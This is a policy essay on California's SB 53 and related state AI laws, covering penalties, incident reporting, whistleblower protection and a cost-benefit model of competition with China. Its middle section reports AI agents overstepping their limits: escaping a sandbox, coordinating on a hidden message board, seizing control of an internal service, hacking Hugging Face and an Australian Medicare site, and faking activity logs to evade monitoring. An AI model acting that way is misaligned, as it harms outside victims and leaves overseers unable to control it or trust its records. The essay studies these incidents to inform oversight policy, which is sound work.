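Investors and insurers are also likely readers. According to the nonprofits' complaint, Anthropic warned in a filing for its planned share sale that harm from a catastrophic AI incident could be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover. A company that needs investors has some reason to worry when a watchdog shows it has ignored its own safety policy. How much it worries will depend on whether investors think safety affects profits, and there is little evidence on this so far.

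Private groups can also sue, though not for penalties under SB 53. In September, two months before the state did, a public-interest law nonprofit sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. Like the later suit against five companies, it shows that outsiders will act on what they learn, and that they may have to rely on other laws.

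Fines under SB 53 are too small to deter a large company by themselves. Suppose a company with $10 billion in annual revenue can release a model one week early by skipping an assessment it promised, and the model raises its revenue by 1%. The extra week is worth about $1.9 million, nearly twice the maximum penalty for a single violation. If the company thinks it has a one-in-four chance of getting caught, the penalty would have to be above $7.7 million for skipping the assessment to lose money on average.

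A court could count a separate violation for each of the four categories in each of the three OpenAI releases, which would bring the maximum penalty to $12 million. By comparison, the European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue for developers of general-purpose models, or $300 million for a company with $10 billion in revenue.

Supporters of SB 53 can reply that the financial penalty matters less than the court's finding. A ruling that a company broke its own safety policy could scare off customers, strengthen other people's lawsuits and help persuade legislators to pass stricter rules. This is plausible but untested, because there is no known judgment under the law. OpenAI kept its omission in place through at least two more releases after the GPT-5.6 preview, which suggests that it was not very worried about such a ruling.

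The small fines are also part of the reason the law costs so little, which supporters can cite against the objection that it helps China. They can still consistently call for larger fines, because these would cost nothing to a company that keeps its promises. California could raise the maximum to a percentage of revenue for deliberate or repeated violations and keep the present protection for reasonable statements made in good faith. An honest company would have no extra tests to run or reports to write. Its lawyers would probably want vaguer commitments, though, so California would do better to add Illinois's audits and New York's demand for detail before raising the fines.

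## Early warning of dangers in domestic systems

Fines and audits apply after a company has broken a promise. Supporters of the state laws also hope for *early warning*, which is information that reaches someone who can act on it before serious harm occurs. The recipient could be a state official, a manager in the same company, a rival developer whose models have the same fault, or the owner of a computer system that a model is breaking into.

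A warning can fail because nobody at the developer notices the danger, an engineer notices it but doesn't see what it means, the company understands it but keeps quiet, or the report goes to an office with no power to act. The Hugging Face hack of July 2026 is the best test so far of SB 53 as a warning system, and the result was poor. A state official said the law didn't require OpenAI to report the hack.

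### How the state can find out

Under SB 53, California can learn of a danger from an incident report, an internal-use summary or a whistleblower.

An incident report describes a single event soon after the company discovers it. Cal OES's portal also takes reports from the public, so the victim of a rogue model could file one even if the developer didn't. But the victim would first have to work out that a frontier model was responsible.

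Internal-use summaries can reveal a danger that grows without any single event to report. For example, when OpenAI looked back at one training run, it found that its models had probed the limits of their environment more often as training went on. An official who read about such a trend could ask what the company was doing about it. But a summary may be three months out of date, and the developer decides what to assess.

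Neither document helps if managers choose not to investigate a danger, or if they omit it from the documents. An employee can still report it, but the state then depends on someone who happens to know about the danger, qualifies for legal protection and is willing to risk their career.

### The Hugging Face hack

The problem began in May, two months before the public heard of it. OpenAI's technical report describes an agent (a model that uses tools to work through long tasks) whose training task depended on files it couldn't reach. It tried to get online by breaking into an internal service that supplied software packages. It failed, but left a file behind. Four days later, another agent used the same service to leave a note asking other agents for a missing file. More agents found such notes and wrote their own, and soon agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were exchanging messages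 through the service.

By May 26, some had found a way onto the internet. An internal team noticed the message board and the forbidden access around then. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled a security incident in July still didn't know the board existed or understand why it mattered.

On June 27, a security tool flagged agents scanning OpenAI's internal network. Staff traced the activity to a hacking test and advised that it didn't have to stop. On July 4, the agents used the package service so heavily that it crashed. OpenAI discovered that the agents had taken administrator control of the service. The company shut it down, made repairs and resumed its hacking tests on July 7. A day later, the agents were back on the internet with a new message board.

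The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which a model must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking, to measure their full ability. The test included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents guessed that Hugging Face might have the answers.

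AI agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13, using login credentials left exposed online and flaws they discovered in the site's systems. They ran code on 41 of its servers and copied four private code repositories. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that about 1,200 agents had found a message board and 700 joined the attack. Some of them recognized that they were out of bounds. When one hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems, another posted an order to go ahead, with a six-minute deadline.

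Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it without OpenAI's help and told the public on July 16. OpenAI's own alarm went off on July 19. By then, the agents had gone on to attack one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day and announced its role on July 21, eight weeks after its agents first reached the internet through the package service.

In its August 26 account, OpenAI called the hack a "warning shot" for itself and the world. It had let two AI safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate only the period from June 26 to July 13, which left out May and most of June, when a warning would have been most useful. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded.

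### Why OpenAI didn't have to report it

At a state legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. A spokesperson for the agency later said the law isn't meant to require a report of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives two reasons: the hack didn't kill or injure anyone or cause catastrophic harm, and the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running.

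The table applies SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident to the hack and to two other cases.

| Reportable under SB 53 | Hugging Face hack | Australian Medicare breach | Foreign theft of weights that injures nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to weights that causes death or injury | No, because there was no injury | No | No, because there was no injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | No, the harm was too small | No, the harm was too small | No, the model did nothing |
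| Loss of control that causes death or injury | No, because there was no injury | No, because there was no injury | No |
| Deception of the developer that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to bring it out | Arguable | No public evidence of deception | No |

The agents in the hack carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk describes each of these kinds of conduct, but the harm fell short of the scale the definition requires. Nobody died, and there is no sign that the damage came near $1 billion.

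The deception category is harder to dismiss. Sixteen days after Snow spoke, METR and Redwood published their finding that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which sounds a lot like using deception to subvert a developer's monitoring. The exclusion for tests is narrower than KQED's account suggests, because it covers only a test designed to bring out the deceptive behavior. ExploitGym measures whether a model can hack software, and faking logs isn't part of that test. The May breakouts happened during training, so the exclusion might not apply to them, though it is less clear that the agents deceived anybody then.

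OpenAI could reply that agents trying to cheat on a test don't show a materially increased risk of catastrophe. That is reasonable, but hard to reconcile with the company's own description of a warning shot. Fischer and Presta (2026), more cautious than Snow, say in *AI Goes Off Script* that no breakout so far has "clearly met that bar." This kind of uncertainty makes companies less likely to report, since their lawyers will rarely choose the stricter reading.

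The New York and Illinois laws weren't yet in force, but they use essentially the same definition, so the answers would have been the same under them. If the deception category applied, OpenAI would have had to report within 72 hours instead of 15 days, and in Illinois to the attorney general as well as the emergency agency.

### A breach in Australia and a theft without injuries

In June, another OpenAI agent broke into a website that provides statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach to tell the Australian government, then emailed a general public inbox. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government didn't hear until September, and that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely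 unacceptable." OpenAI apologized and admitted that it should have shared its early findings before finishing its investigation.

SB 53 didn't require a report here either, and a broader definition might not have helped Australia much. Any report would have gone to Cal OES, which may pass it to other state bodies or the federal government. SB 53 doesn't require anyone to tell the victim, although a separate California law requires hacked companies to disclose breaches of personal data. If legislators want victims to be warned, they will have to add a duty to notify them.

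Suppose a foreign intelligence service copies a leading model's weights and nobody gets hurt. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a theft is reportable if it "results in death or bodily injury," which this one does not. The company might argue that it lost property worth more than $1 billion, but the catastrophic-risk category also requires the model itself to do something dangerous, and here people carried out the theft.

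The theft would become reportable if the thieves used the model to injure someone. By then they might have had it for a year, and the company might not be able to tell that they had used its model. This gap is harder to defend than the others. A state may have good reasons not to want a report every time an agent misbehaves in a test, but thefts of frontier weights should be rare enough for an official to read about every one.

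These cases seriously weaken any claim that SB 53 already gives California early warning. Apart from deception by a model, everything on the law's list becomes reportable only after the harm has happened. But there was something to warn about, since OpenAI's staff had seen important parts of the problem weeks before the hack.

### What an earlier report could have changed

If SB 53 had required a developer to report whenever it learned that its agents had escaped their controls, the deadline would have depended on which discovery started the reporting period.

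| What OpenAI had found | Due within 72 hours | Due within 15 days |
|---|---|---|
| About May 26: message board and forbidden internet access | May 29 | June 10 |
| June 27: agents scanning the internal network | June 30 | July 12 |
| July 5: agents in control of the package service | July 8 | July 20 |
| July 19: the activity later tied to Hugging Face | July 22 | August 3 |

The agents broke into Hugging Face on July 11. Under either deadline, a report on what the internal team saw in May would have arrived at least a month earlier. If the deadline had been counted from the June alarm, only the 72-hour limit in New York and Illinois would have produced a report before the break-in, which is a good argument for their version.

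It is less obvious what Cal OES would have done with the report, since LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the agency has no clear power to make a company change its behavior. The duty to report might have done more good inside OpenAI. Executives and lawyers usually want to read a report before it goes to a state agency, so what the internal team knew would probably have reached people with the authority to stop the tests.

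Other developers could have benefited too. After OpenAI's announcement, developers quickly found similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed before, according to *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026). They might have looked in June if Cal OES had told them what to look for, but SB 53 doesn't provide for such sharing.

OpenAI told the public two days after the July 19 alarm, faster than any of the three laws would have required. An opponent of broader reporting could cite that speed, but Hugging Face had already announced the attack, so OpenAI had little chance of keeping it quiet. Companies have been slower when their victims hadn't gone public. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and Fischer and Presta say that Google took nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when *The Wall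 Street Journal* asked for comment. In May, OpenAI agents hijacked a German website, and Reuters revealed the hijacking in September.

### The proposed repairs

On September 18, Governor Newsom responded to the summer's incidents with *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026). The order gave California's Government Operations Agency until November 16 to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws. On early warning, Newsom asked about adding "a range of loss-of-control incidents" to the definition of a critical safety incident, broad enough to cover the recently reported ones. He also asked about placing independent verifiers inside the laboratories, having them check each company's safety documents, and requiring a working "kill switch."

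The revised definition would cover the Hugging Face hack and the Medicare breach. It probably wouldn't cover the theft of weights by human spies, which isn't a loss of control in the ordinary sense, so legislators would need to remove the injury requirement from the weight-theft category separately.

The agency's recommendations, released on November 18, include expanded incident reporting, independent testing throughout training and deployment, and state authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to a summary from the governor's office, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). Cal OES can receive a warning but cannot act on it, and shutdown authority would solve that problem. It would also go well beyond transparency, into the kind of regulation that critics of SB 53 feared would follow.

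None of this is law yet. *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026) reports that Newsom said on December 1 that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations and that he would issue another order to help agencies prepare for them. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised "full incident reporting." Timing may be the bigger obstacle, because California bills usually take effect the following January (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*), so one that passes in 2027 would normally apply from 2028. Lawmakers can avoid the wait by adding an urgency clause, which needs a two-thirds vote, or by passing the bill in a special session.

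They could use an existing definition. In October, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance that defines a *control incident* as one in which an agent, without instructions, does something significant that compromises the limits its operator has set. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) notes that such an event counts whether or not it affects anyone outside the company. The guidance also covers near misses. What OpenAI's internal team saw in May would almost certainly qualify as a control incident or a near miss.

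A better definition won't help if the developer doesn't know what its models are doing. In July, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police during testing. The company discovered this in late September and told the police in early October. A 72-hour deadline that starts at discovery would have done little to shorten the delay.

To address this problem, OpenAI has asked California to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation. The company says the guardrails in its public products would have flagged the Hugging Face activity as unsafe, meaning that much of the technology already existed. Mandatory monitoring would cost far more than paperwork. But if California broadened reporting without requiring monitoring, a company could avoid embarrassing reports by not looking hard for problems.

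Legal risk can also discourage candid reporting, because a report that explains what failed and when the company found out can help plaintiffs and prosecutors. California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack in November, as Lecher reported. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends trying out "safe harbor" arrangements, under which a company that reports early gets some legal protection. A limited version seems sensible, in which the state agrees not to use a prompt report as evidence against the company that filed it but can still prove the same facts by other means. Full immunity would be too generous, because a careless company could then escape responsibility by filing a report.

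GovAI, an AI policy research organization, also wants independent investigations of the most serious incidents, rules on what data developers must preserve, and follow-up to make sure developers fix what went wrong. The limits that OpenAI placed on METR and Redwood are a good reason for independent investigations, because an investigator chosen by the state could have asked what OpenAI knew in May.

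### Whether broad reporting would flood a small agency

If every escape and near miss is reportable, Cal OES might receive so many reports that it overlooks the important ones. OpenAI has told the attorney general that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If each of the five to eight companies that SB 53 is thought to cover had 80 such events a year, the state would receive 400 to 640 reports. California once expected to need eight people to review incidents and enforce the law. Eight people would each have about one or two reports a week, which is manageable if most reports are short.

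There could be far more near misses, and the total would depend heavily on how the state counts them. Seven hundred agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. A badly written rule might require 700 reports for that one attack, or let a company report months of separate breakouts as one continuing incident.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a November report from the Carnegie Endowment, counts the sorting of incident information among the early design choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. The state could reasonably require developers to file a report within 72 hours if a model reaches an outside system, takes administrator control of an internal one or interferes with monitoring, or if someone steals its weights. Developers could put everything else in a table in their internal-use summaries, with a count for each type of event. The state could then see a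 rising trend without reading hundreds of separate accounts.

The flooding objection is therefore a good reason to sort reports by seriousness, but not to keep the present definition, under which the agency could wait years for its first report.

### What whistleblowers can add

An employee who understood what was happening in May could have warned the state without waiting for the company, but SB 53 would probably not have protected many of the people in a position to do so. It covers employees whose jobs involve dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents, which might not have included an engineer who maintained the package service and found strange notes in it. Late amendments to the bill narrowed the group, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025).

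An employee who qualified would also have needed reasonable cause to believe that OpenAI was breaking the law or that its work posed a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. The evidence in May was that agents were trading notes about missing files and getting online without permission. A cautious employee would have had trouble claiming at the time that this threatened more than 50 lives, though it looks ominous now.

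The recipients of these warnings also have limited power. LawAI finds that the attorney general has no clear mandate to step in unless the company has broken the law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks. The penalty for retaliating against a whistleblower is only $10,000 per violation, a hundredth of SB 53's maximum for other violations. That is 0.002% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year.

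Moses takes a more favorable view, calling the protection "relatively good" and a lower priority for new legislation than letting outside evaluators into the laboratories. Moses has a point, because the law puts a heavy burden of proof on the company when an employee sues over a firing. But that helps only people the law covers. Extending it to every employee and contractor who reports a danger in good faith would add little burden, and it would protect the people most likely to come across a problem they weren't assigned to look for.

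### Evidence for later laws

A report that comes too late to stop one incident may help to prevent the next. Ziosi describes an "evidence dilemma" for lawmakers, who may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. On this account, SB 53 is largely meant to produce evidence about AI risks to improve later laws. One of the Carnegie report's writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, helped lead the expert group that first recommended this approach to Newsom, so the report isn't a neutral assessment of it. But the argument is sound, and the Hugging Face hack is a good example of what such evidence can do.

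OpenAI's investigation found that agents given tasks they couldn't solve kept trying riskier things instead of giving up. Many already had the correct answer but kept attacking because they wrongly believed the grading software would also check how they had found it. Any developer can use these findings to remove impossible tasks from its tests or give its models an acceptable way to stop. Legislators can also learn from the case that testing may be as dangerous as release, which SB 53's drafters didn't fully anticipate.

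However, OpenAI published this evidence voluntarily, not because of SB 53. Mandatory reports collected over time could show much more, such as which failures recur and which safeguards catch them. Voluntary disclosures are a poor substitute because companies choose which incidents to describe and how much to say.

Cal OES has disclosed very little about the reports it receives. Its web page on SB 53 explains how to file one but doesn't say how many have arrived. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

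Starting January 1, 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual summary of incidents, which the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) describes as "anonymized and aggregated." Under the present definition of an incident, the summary may contain almost nothing. If it listed no incidents for 2026, legislators would know that no company had reported an incident of the listed kinds, but not whether companies had complied with the law. They also wouldn't know whether developers had filed their internal-use summaries, because the annual summary has to cover only incidents. Cal OES could answer part of Bauer-Kahan's question by adding the number of developers that have filed internal-use summaries, without naming them or revealing anything about their models.

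## Whether the benefits depend on what China does

California can make SB 53 catch more incidents whatever China does. But whether the law is worth having could still depend on China, because a day's delay or a leaked fact could harm the United States far more if China were about to catch up.

A law has *unconditional value* if it does more good than harm under every plausible course China might take. This is a stronger claim than saying the law does more good than harm on average, since such a law could still do serious harm in one unlikely case. It is also stronger than saying the law does little harm, since even a little harm outweighs the benefits of a law that prevents nothing.

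### A calculation with three Chinas

The net value of a transparency law over one year is roughly

*N* = *r* × *L* − *d* × *v* − *k*

where *r* is the fall in the probability of a serious accident with an American AI system, *L* is the loss from such an accident, *d* is the number of days by which the law delays US frontier development, *v* is the value of one day of the American lead, and *k* is the harm from information the law leaks to rivals. China's behavior changes *v* and *k*. Assume for now that it doesn't change *r* or *L*.

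These numbers are all illustrative assumptions. Suppose that a serious accident and a Chinese victory in the AI race would each cost $1 trillion, and that the law cuts the yearly chance of an accident from 1% to 0.9%. The law then prevents one accident in ten, which is worth $1 billion a year. Suppose also that it delays development by half a day a year, about the delay that holding up one training run for a week might cause. The value of a day's lead is the chance that losing that day causes China to win, multiplied by $1 trillion.

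| | China is cautious | China races from behind | China is level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a day's delay hands China the victory | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Value of a day's lead | $10 million | $100 million | $1 billion |
| Harm from leaked information | $10 million | $50 million | $200 million |
| Net value of the law with half a day's delay | $985 million | $900 million | $300 million |
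| Delay at which the law stops paying | 99 days | 9.5 days | 19 hours |

With these inputs, the law is worth having whatever China does, but only by a margin of about seven hours if China is level with the United States. The middle column is probably closest to the present, with the United States about seven months ahead.

The chances in the top row are guesses, but they can be compared with at least one published figure. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models a race in which a one-year head start multiplies a laboratory's odds of winning by about 2.5. Gan fitted that figure to three American laboratories competing for a commercial prize, so applying it to two countries is questionable. If it did apply, a day's delay would reduce the United States' probability of winning by about 1 in 1,700 if it was seven months ahead and 1 in 1,600 if the two countries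 were level. The law's benefits would then outweigh the harm from delay only if the delay was shorter than about 40 hours in the first case and 31 hours in the second.

Those two results are so close because arriving early in Gan's race helps but doesn't determine who wins. A level race is much more dangerous than the others only if the winner takes nearly everything.

Companies' complaints about delay are a poor guide to *v*, because much of what a laboratory fears losing would go to another American laboratory, which would not help China. In Gan's main scenario, a racing laboratory accepts another month's delay only if the delay removes 33 times as much danger as the laboratories would require if they decided together.

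### Which input decides the answer

Now suppose the law prevents only one accident in 50, so its benefit is $200 million a year. It still has a net benefit of $185 million if China is cautious and $100 million if China races from behind, but a net loss of $500 million if China is level. If the chances of those cases are 30%, 60% and 10%, the law is worth about $66 million on average, which makes it a good bet even though its value depends on what China does.

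The figure for SB 53 in its present form may well be closer to one in 50 than one in ten, given that the law didn't require a report of the Hugging Face hack. But half a day is probably too high an estimate of the delay, since the law doesn't make anyone wait, and the published documents have revealed little that would help a rival. With two hours of delay and $50 million of leakage, even the weaker law would have a net benefit of $67 million if China were level with the United States.

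The next table goes back to the original numbers and makes one input at a time ten times worse.

| Input made ten times worse | Net value, China behind | Net value, China level |
|---|---|---|
| None | $900 million | $300 million |
| Fall in accident risk | $0 | −$600 million |
| Days of delay, or the value of a day | $450 million | −$4.2 billion |
| Leakage | $450 million | −$1.5 billion |

While China is behind, whether the law is worthwhile depends mostly on whether it prevents accidents. If China catches up, it will depend mostly on how much the law delays research. For now, legislators would therefore do more good by fixing the definition of an incident than by reducing paperwork, but they should avoid adding any step that makes researchers wait, because China may catch up.

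Disclosure also gives officials evidence for later decisions, which the formula leaves out. Amodei has described transparency legislation as one of several measures that keep options open or prepare for a fast reaction, though he called such measures "not enough."

Better evidence could save time as well as lives. Suppose officials who know little about a new danger might panic and suspend frontier development for 60 days unnecessarily. If disclosure cut the yearly chance of that by 0.8 percentage points, it would save, on average, about the half day of delay it causes. This is true in all three cases because it doesn't depend on how much a day is worth, but the law's benefits would still have to outweigh any harm from leakage.

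### What racing does to the benefit

A closer race could make accidents more likely, which would give the law more to prevent. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing means giving up some safety for a competitive advantage, because speed leaves less room for caution and for society to adapt. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how this can happen when one company announces a breakthrough and the others hurry out their own releases, cutting short the safety tests they had planned.

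There is also a little experimental evidence. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people playing a simplified race were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind, and they also responded to their opponent's last move. If the same is true of companies, American laboratories would take more risks once China drew level, because they would be behind more often. But the participants were volunteers in a game, and chief executives may behave differently because they have lawyers, customers and much more at stake.

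If a level race doubled the yearly chance of an accident to 2% and the law still prevented one in ten accidents, the law's benefit would double. It could then cause up to 43 hours of delay, instead of 19, before its harms outweighed its benefits.

A transparency law that would otherwise prevent one in ten AI accidents might prevent a smaller share during a race with China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if the alternative was to fall behind a rival. Such officials could read an alarming report and do nothing. If racing doubled the number of accidents but the law then prevented fewer than one in twenty, the law would be less valuable than it would have been without the race.

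This affects confidential reports more than public ones. When only a few officials see a warning, they can ignore it with few consequences for themselves, whereas a published warning also reaches journalists, investors and the officials' political opponents. The same paper predicts that racing will make developers more secretive, so the public would probably lose voluntary disclosures at the same time as officials became less willing to act.

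An accident could also weaken the American position in the race. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) says that misuse and malfunctions can erode trust and impede adoption. That matters directly in David Sacks's version of the race, in which the country with the most popular platform wins. But the effect on the calculation is modest. If an accident stopped American frontier work for 60 days while China was level with the United States, the stoppage would add $60 billion to a $1 trillion loss and raise the law's net value from $300 million to $360 million.

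### Warnings that speed up a rival

Disclosure could also make the race faster. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a laboratory with proof that its AI has a dangerous ability. If the laboratory warns the public, defenders can patch their software or tighten access, which makes an accident less likely. But dangerous abilities are more common in advanced projects, so a rival may conclude from the warning that it is falling behind and speed up, which raises the risk again.

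Companies react to news of this kind. Ding cites OpenAI's account of hearing rumors of a breakthrough elsewhere and, within days, starting a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids move.

In one of Ding's numerical examples, laboratories get a moderate reward if they choose to warn. About 61% of public warnings make the rival speed up, but the warnings still lower the chance of an accident by 0.02 percentage points. If laboratories can also warn defenders confidentially, that share falls to about 8% and the reduction in risk becomes more than six times as large.

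Ding also finds that a laboratory whose only reason to warn others is to avoid an accident that would harm it too will do so only when the warning lowers the risk on balance. A legal duty to warn removes that safeguard. If a law forced every laboratory in Ding's example to publish every dangerous finding, the rival would speed up every time, and the chance of an accident would rise by 0.2 percentage points. If the law instead required laboratories to send the same findings confidentially to a smaller group of defenders, the chance would fall by 0.4 points.

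This is a better argument against publication than the usual one about trade secrets, because it applies even to a document with no technical details. It has limited force against SB 53's transparency reports, since a rival can usually test a released model. It has the most force against publishing what companies now tell Cal OES about their internal models.

But in Ding's model, confidentiality helps only because the warning still reaches people who can defend themselves. SB 53 doesn't require Cal OES to pass warnings to anyone who could patch the affected systems. If a confidential report stays in the state office, it doesn't alert the rival, but it doesn't help anyone defend themselves either.

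Letting rivals see more of each other's progress might slow the race in some conditions. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that profit from being ahead but would both lose everything in a disaster. If the risk of disaster is low enough, the firms race no matter what they can see, but they can hold back when it is high enough, even if they see each other's progress late. In between, restraint depends on how quickly each firm can catch the other cheating. For example, if the agreed pace is half of full speed, a firm that secretly works at full speed for four months gets two extra months' worth of full-speed work done before its rival can respond.

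Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. If so, both countries would benefit from knowing about each other's unreleased models. SB 53 provides almost none of this information because the internal-use summaries are confidential. Publishing them would help China check whether the United States was holding back, but would also send the kind of signal that makes Ding's rival speed up.

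More transparency doesn't always encourage restraint. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh find that when firms only partly trust each other, faster news can make each wait for the other to stop first. Restraint can therefore collapse before the news becomes fast enough to restore it. Neither paper is a reason to publish internal-use summaries while the two countries have no agreement to slow down.

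### How much a lost lead would cost

Opponents of these laws can argue that a Chinese victory would be worse than an accident. In an essay against AI safety regulation, the investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese global dominance "the single greatest risk of AI," as quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

Some supporters of transparency are nearly as worried. Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, told a House committee that America must prevail because AI built in authoritarian countries will be "imbued with authoritarianism." Amodei told ChinaTalk that people who say China will jump ahead if America slows itself down are "absolutely correct." He added that if the United States were two years ahead, it could perhaps use six months of that lead to make its systems safe. The same fraction of a seven-month lead would be 53 days, which is far longer than half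 a day.

In a statement defending SB 53, Amodei said that the real risk to American AI leadership came from something other than the law. He can consistently support SB 53 and worry about American AI leadership as long as the law causes almost no delay.

Suppose Andreessen is right and a Chinese victory would cost $10 trillion. The value of a day's lead and the harm from leakage both rise tenfold. The law then merely breaks even when China is behind, and it loses money when China is level, even if it causes no delay. But if a serious accident would also cost $10 trillion, the law's net benefit has the same sign in every case as it did under the original figures. The result depends on the relative cost of the two disasters, so a critic needs a reason to raise one figure and not the other.

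It is also unclear how a small lead would turn into a victory. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how large it would be and how long it would last. He accepts that the United States can't simply stop, but he finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated," partly because the argument neglects manufacturing, energy and alliances.

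In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, a paper from the research group Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that America's real advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI computing power. More computing power lets a country run more AI researchers at once and use more AI in its economy and military. A few days' delay doesn't shrink that advantage, so *v* could be much lower than the table assumes. Parrack also considers how the argument might fail, for example if export controls broke down, or if China pooled its computing power and American companies couldn't. Either would push *v* back up.

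### Comparing designs

Legislators can't choose what China does, but they can choose a design that performs tolerably in the worst case.

| Design | Fall in accident risk | Delay | Leaked information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential reports to a state | Depends on officials acting or passing warnings on | Very little | Small, unless someone steals the files |
| Full publication | Adds pressure from the public, customers and investors | Very little | The most, and it may prompt a rival to speed up |
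| One federal recipient | Larger if the agency acts, close to zero if it doesn't | Slightly less, with fewer filings | Fewer copies to steal |
| Yearly audits | Larger, because an outsider sees the evidence | Staff time, but nobody has to wait | Small if auditors can't take copies away |
| Emergency clause that suspends the duties | Lost during the suspension | None during the suspension | Almost none during the suspension |

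The first two designs work best together. Public frameworks let outsiders hold a company to its commitments and reveal little about its progress, while confidential reports can include details of a danger that nobody has fixed yet. The state would have to add a duty to warn people at risk, without naming the developer where possible.

If five developers reported to one federal agency instead of three states, they would send 20 internal-use summaries a year instead of 60. Federal officials could also compare the reports with what intelligence agencies know about China. But the system would depend on that one agency, and the present administration has refused even to explain its own testing framework. Until Congress gives an agency a clear duty to act, replacing the states could reduce the benefits of reporting more than it reduces leakage.

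Audits are the best way to make *r* larger, though they don't remove the incentive to race. In September 2026, six companies including Google, OpenAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement to accept internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. Gan argues that the accord won't slow anyone down, because each laboratory still gains as much from speed. Audits could nevertheless reduce the danger by making companies put more into safety. In a scenario that starts with a 75% chance of catastrophe, raising safety work from 5% to 25% of each laboratory's computing power lowers that chance to about 54%, even though the laboratories respond by racing faster.

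An emergency clause would let the governor suspend the duties if China caught up. For the weak law that prevents one accident in 50, the clause would remove the only case in which the law loses money and raise its average value from about $66 million to $116 million. The clause would be a mistake for the stronger law, which is still worth $300 million if China catches up. It would also suspend disclosure when companies were under the most pressure to cut corners. Someone would have to decide when China had caught up, using measurements that can be off by two or three months. If legislators want such a clause, it should postpone publication and leave the confidential reports in place.

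### Rules that make developers wait

The China-competition objection is much stronger against rules that delay or block new models than against rules that mainly produce information. Amodei's latest proposals include both kinds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, sorts them into five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the company with employee-like access, a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a slower pace for the whole frontier. Risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators mainly produce information, as long as developers can keep working while the checks are under way, but a speed limit works only if it causes delay.

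The table shows how much each rule would have to reduce the chance of a serious accident to cover its costs, using the original dollar figures. The delays for the waiting periods are Gould and Bostock's estimates for superintelligence. Each delay is counted once and compared with the total reduction in risk over the whole period.

| Rule | Delay | Fall in risk needed, China behind | Fall in risk needed, China level |
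|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Half a day | 0.01 percentage points | 0.07 points |
| 14-day wait before using each new model for research | 37 days | 0.4 points | 3.7 points |
| 60-day wait | 126 days | 1.3 points | 12.6 points |

If China is level, even the 14-day wait is worthwhile only if it lowers the total chance of an accident by at least 3.7 percentage points. Someone who puts that chance at 1% should therefore reject the wait, while someone who puts it at 75% should accept the wait if it prevents one accident in 20. So people who disagree about these rules are often disagreeing about how dangerous AI is, even when they talk about China.

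Advocates of a long slowdown also take China into account. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. If China refused, he would want the United States to continue "as slowly as possible without losing to China." On his view, then, the value of a domestic speed limit depends on how close China is.

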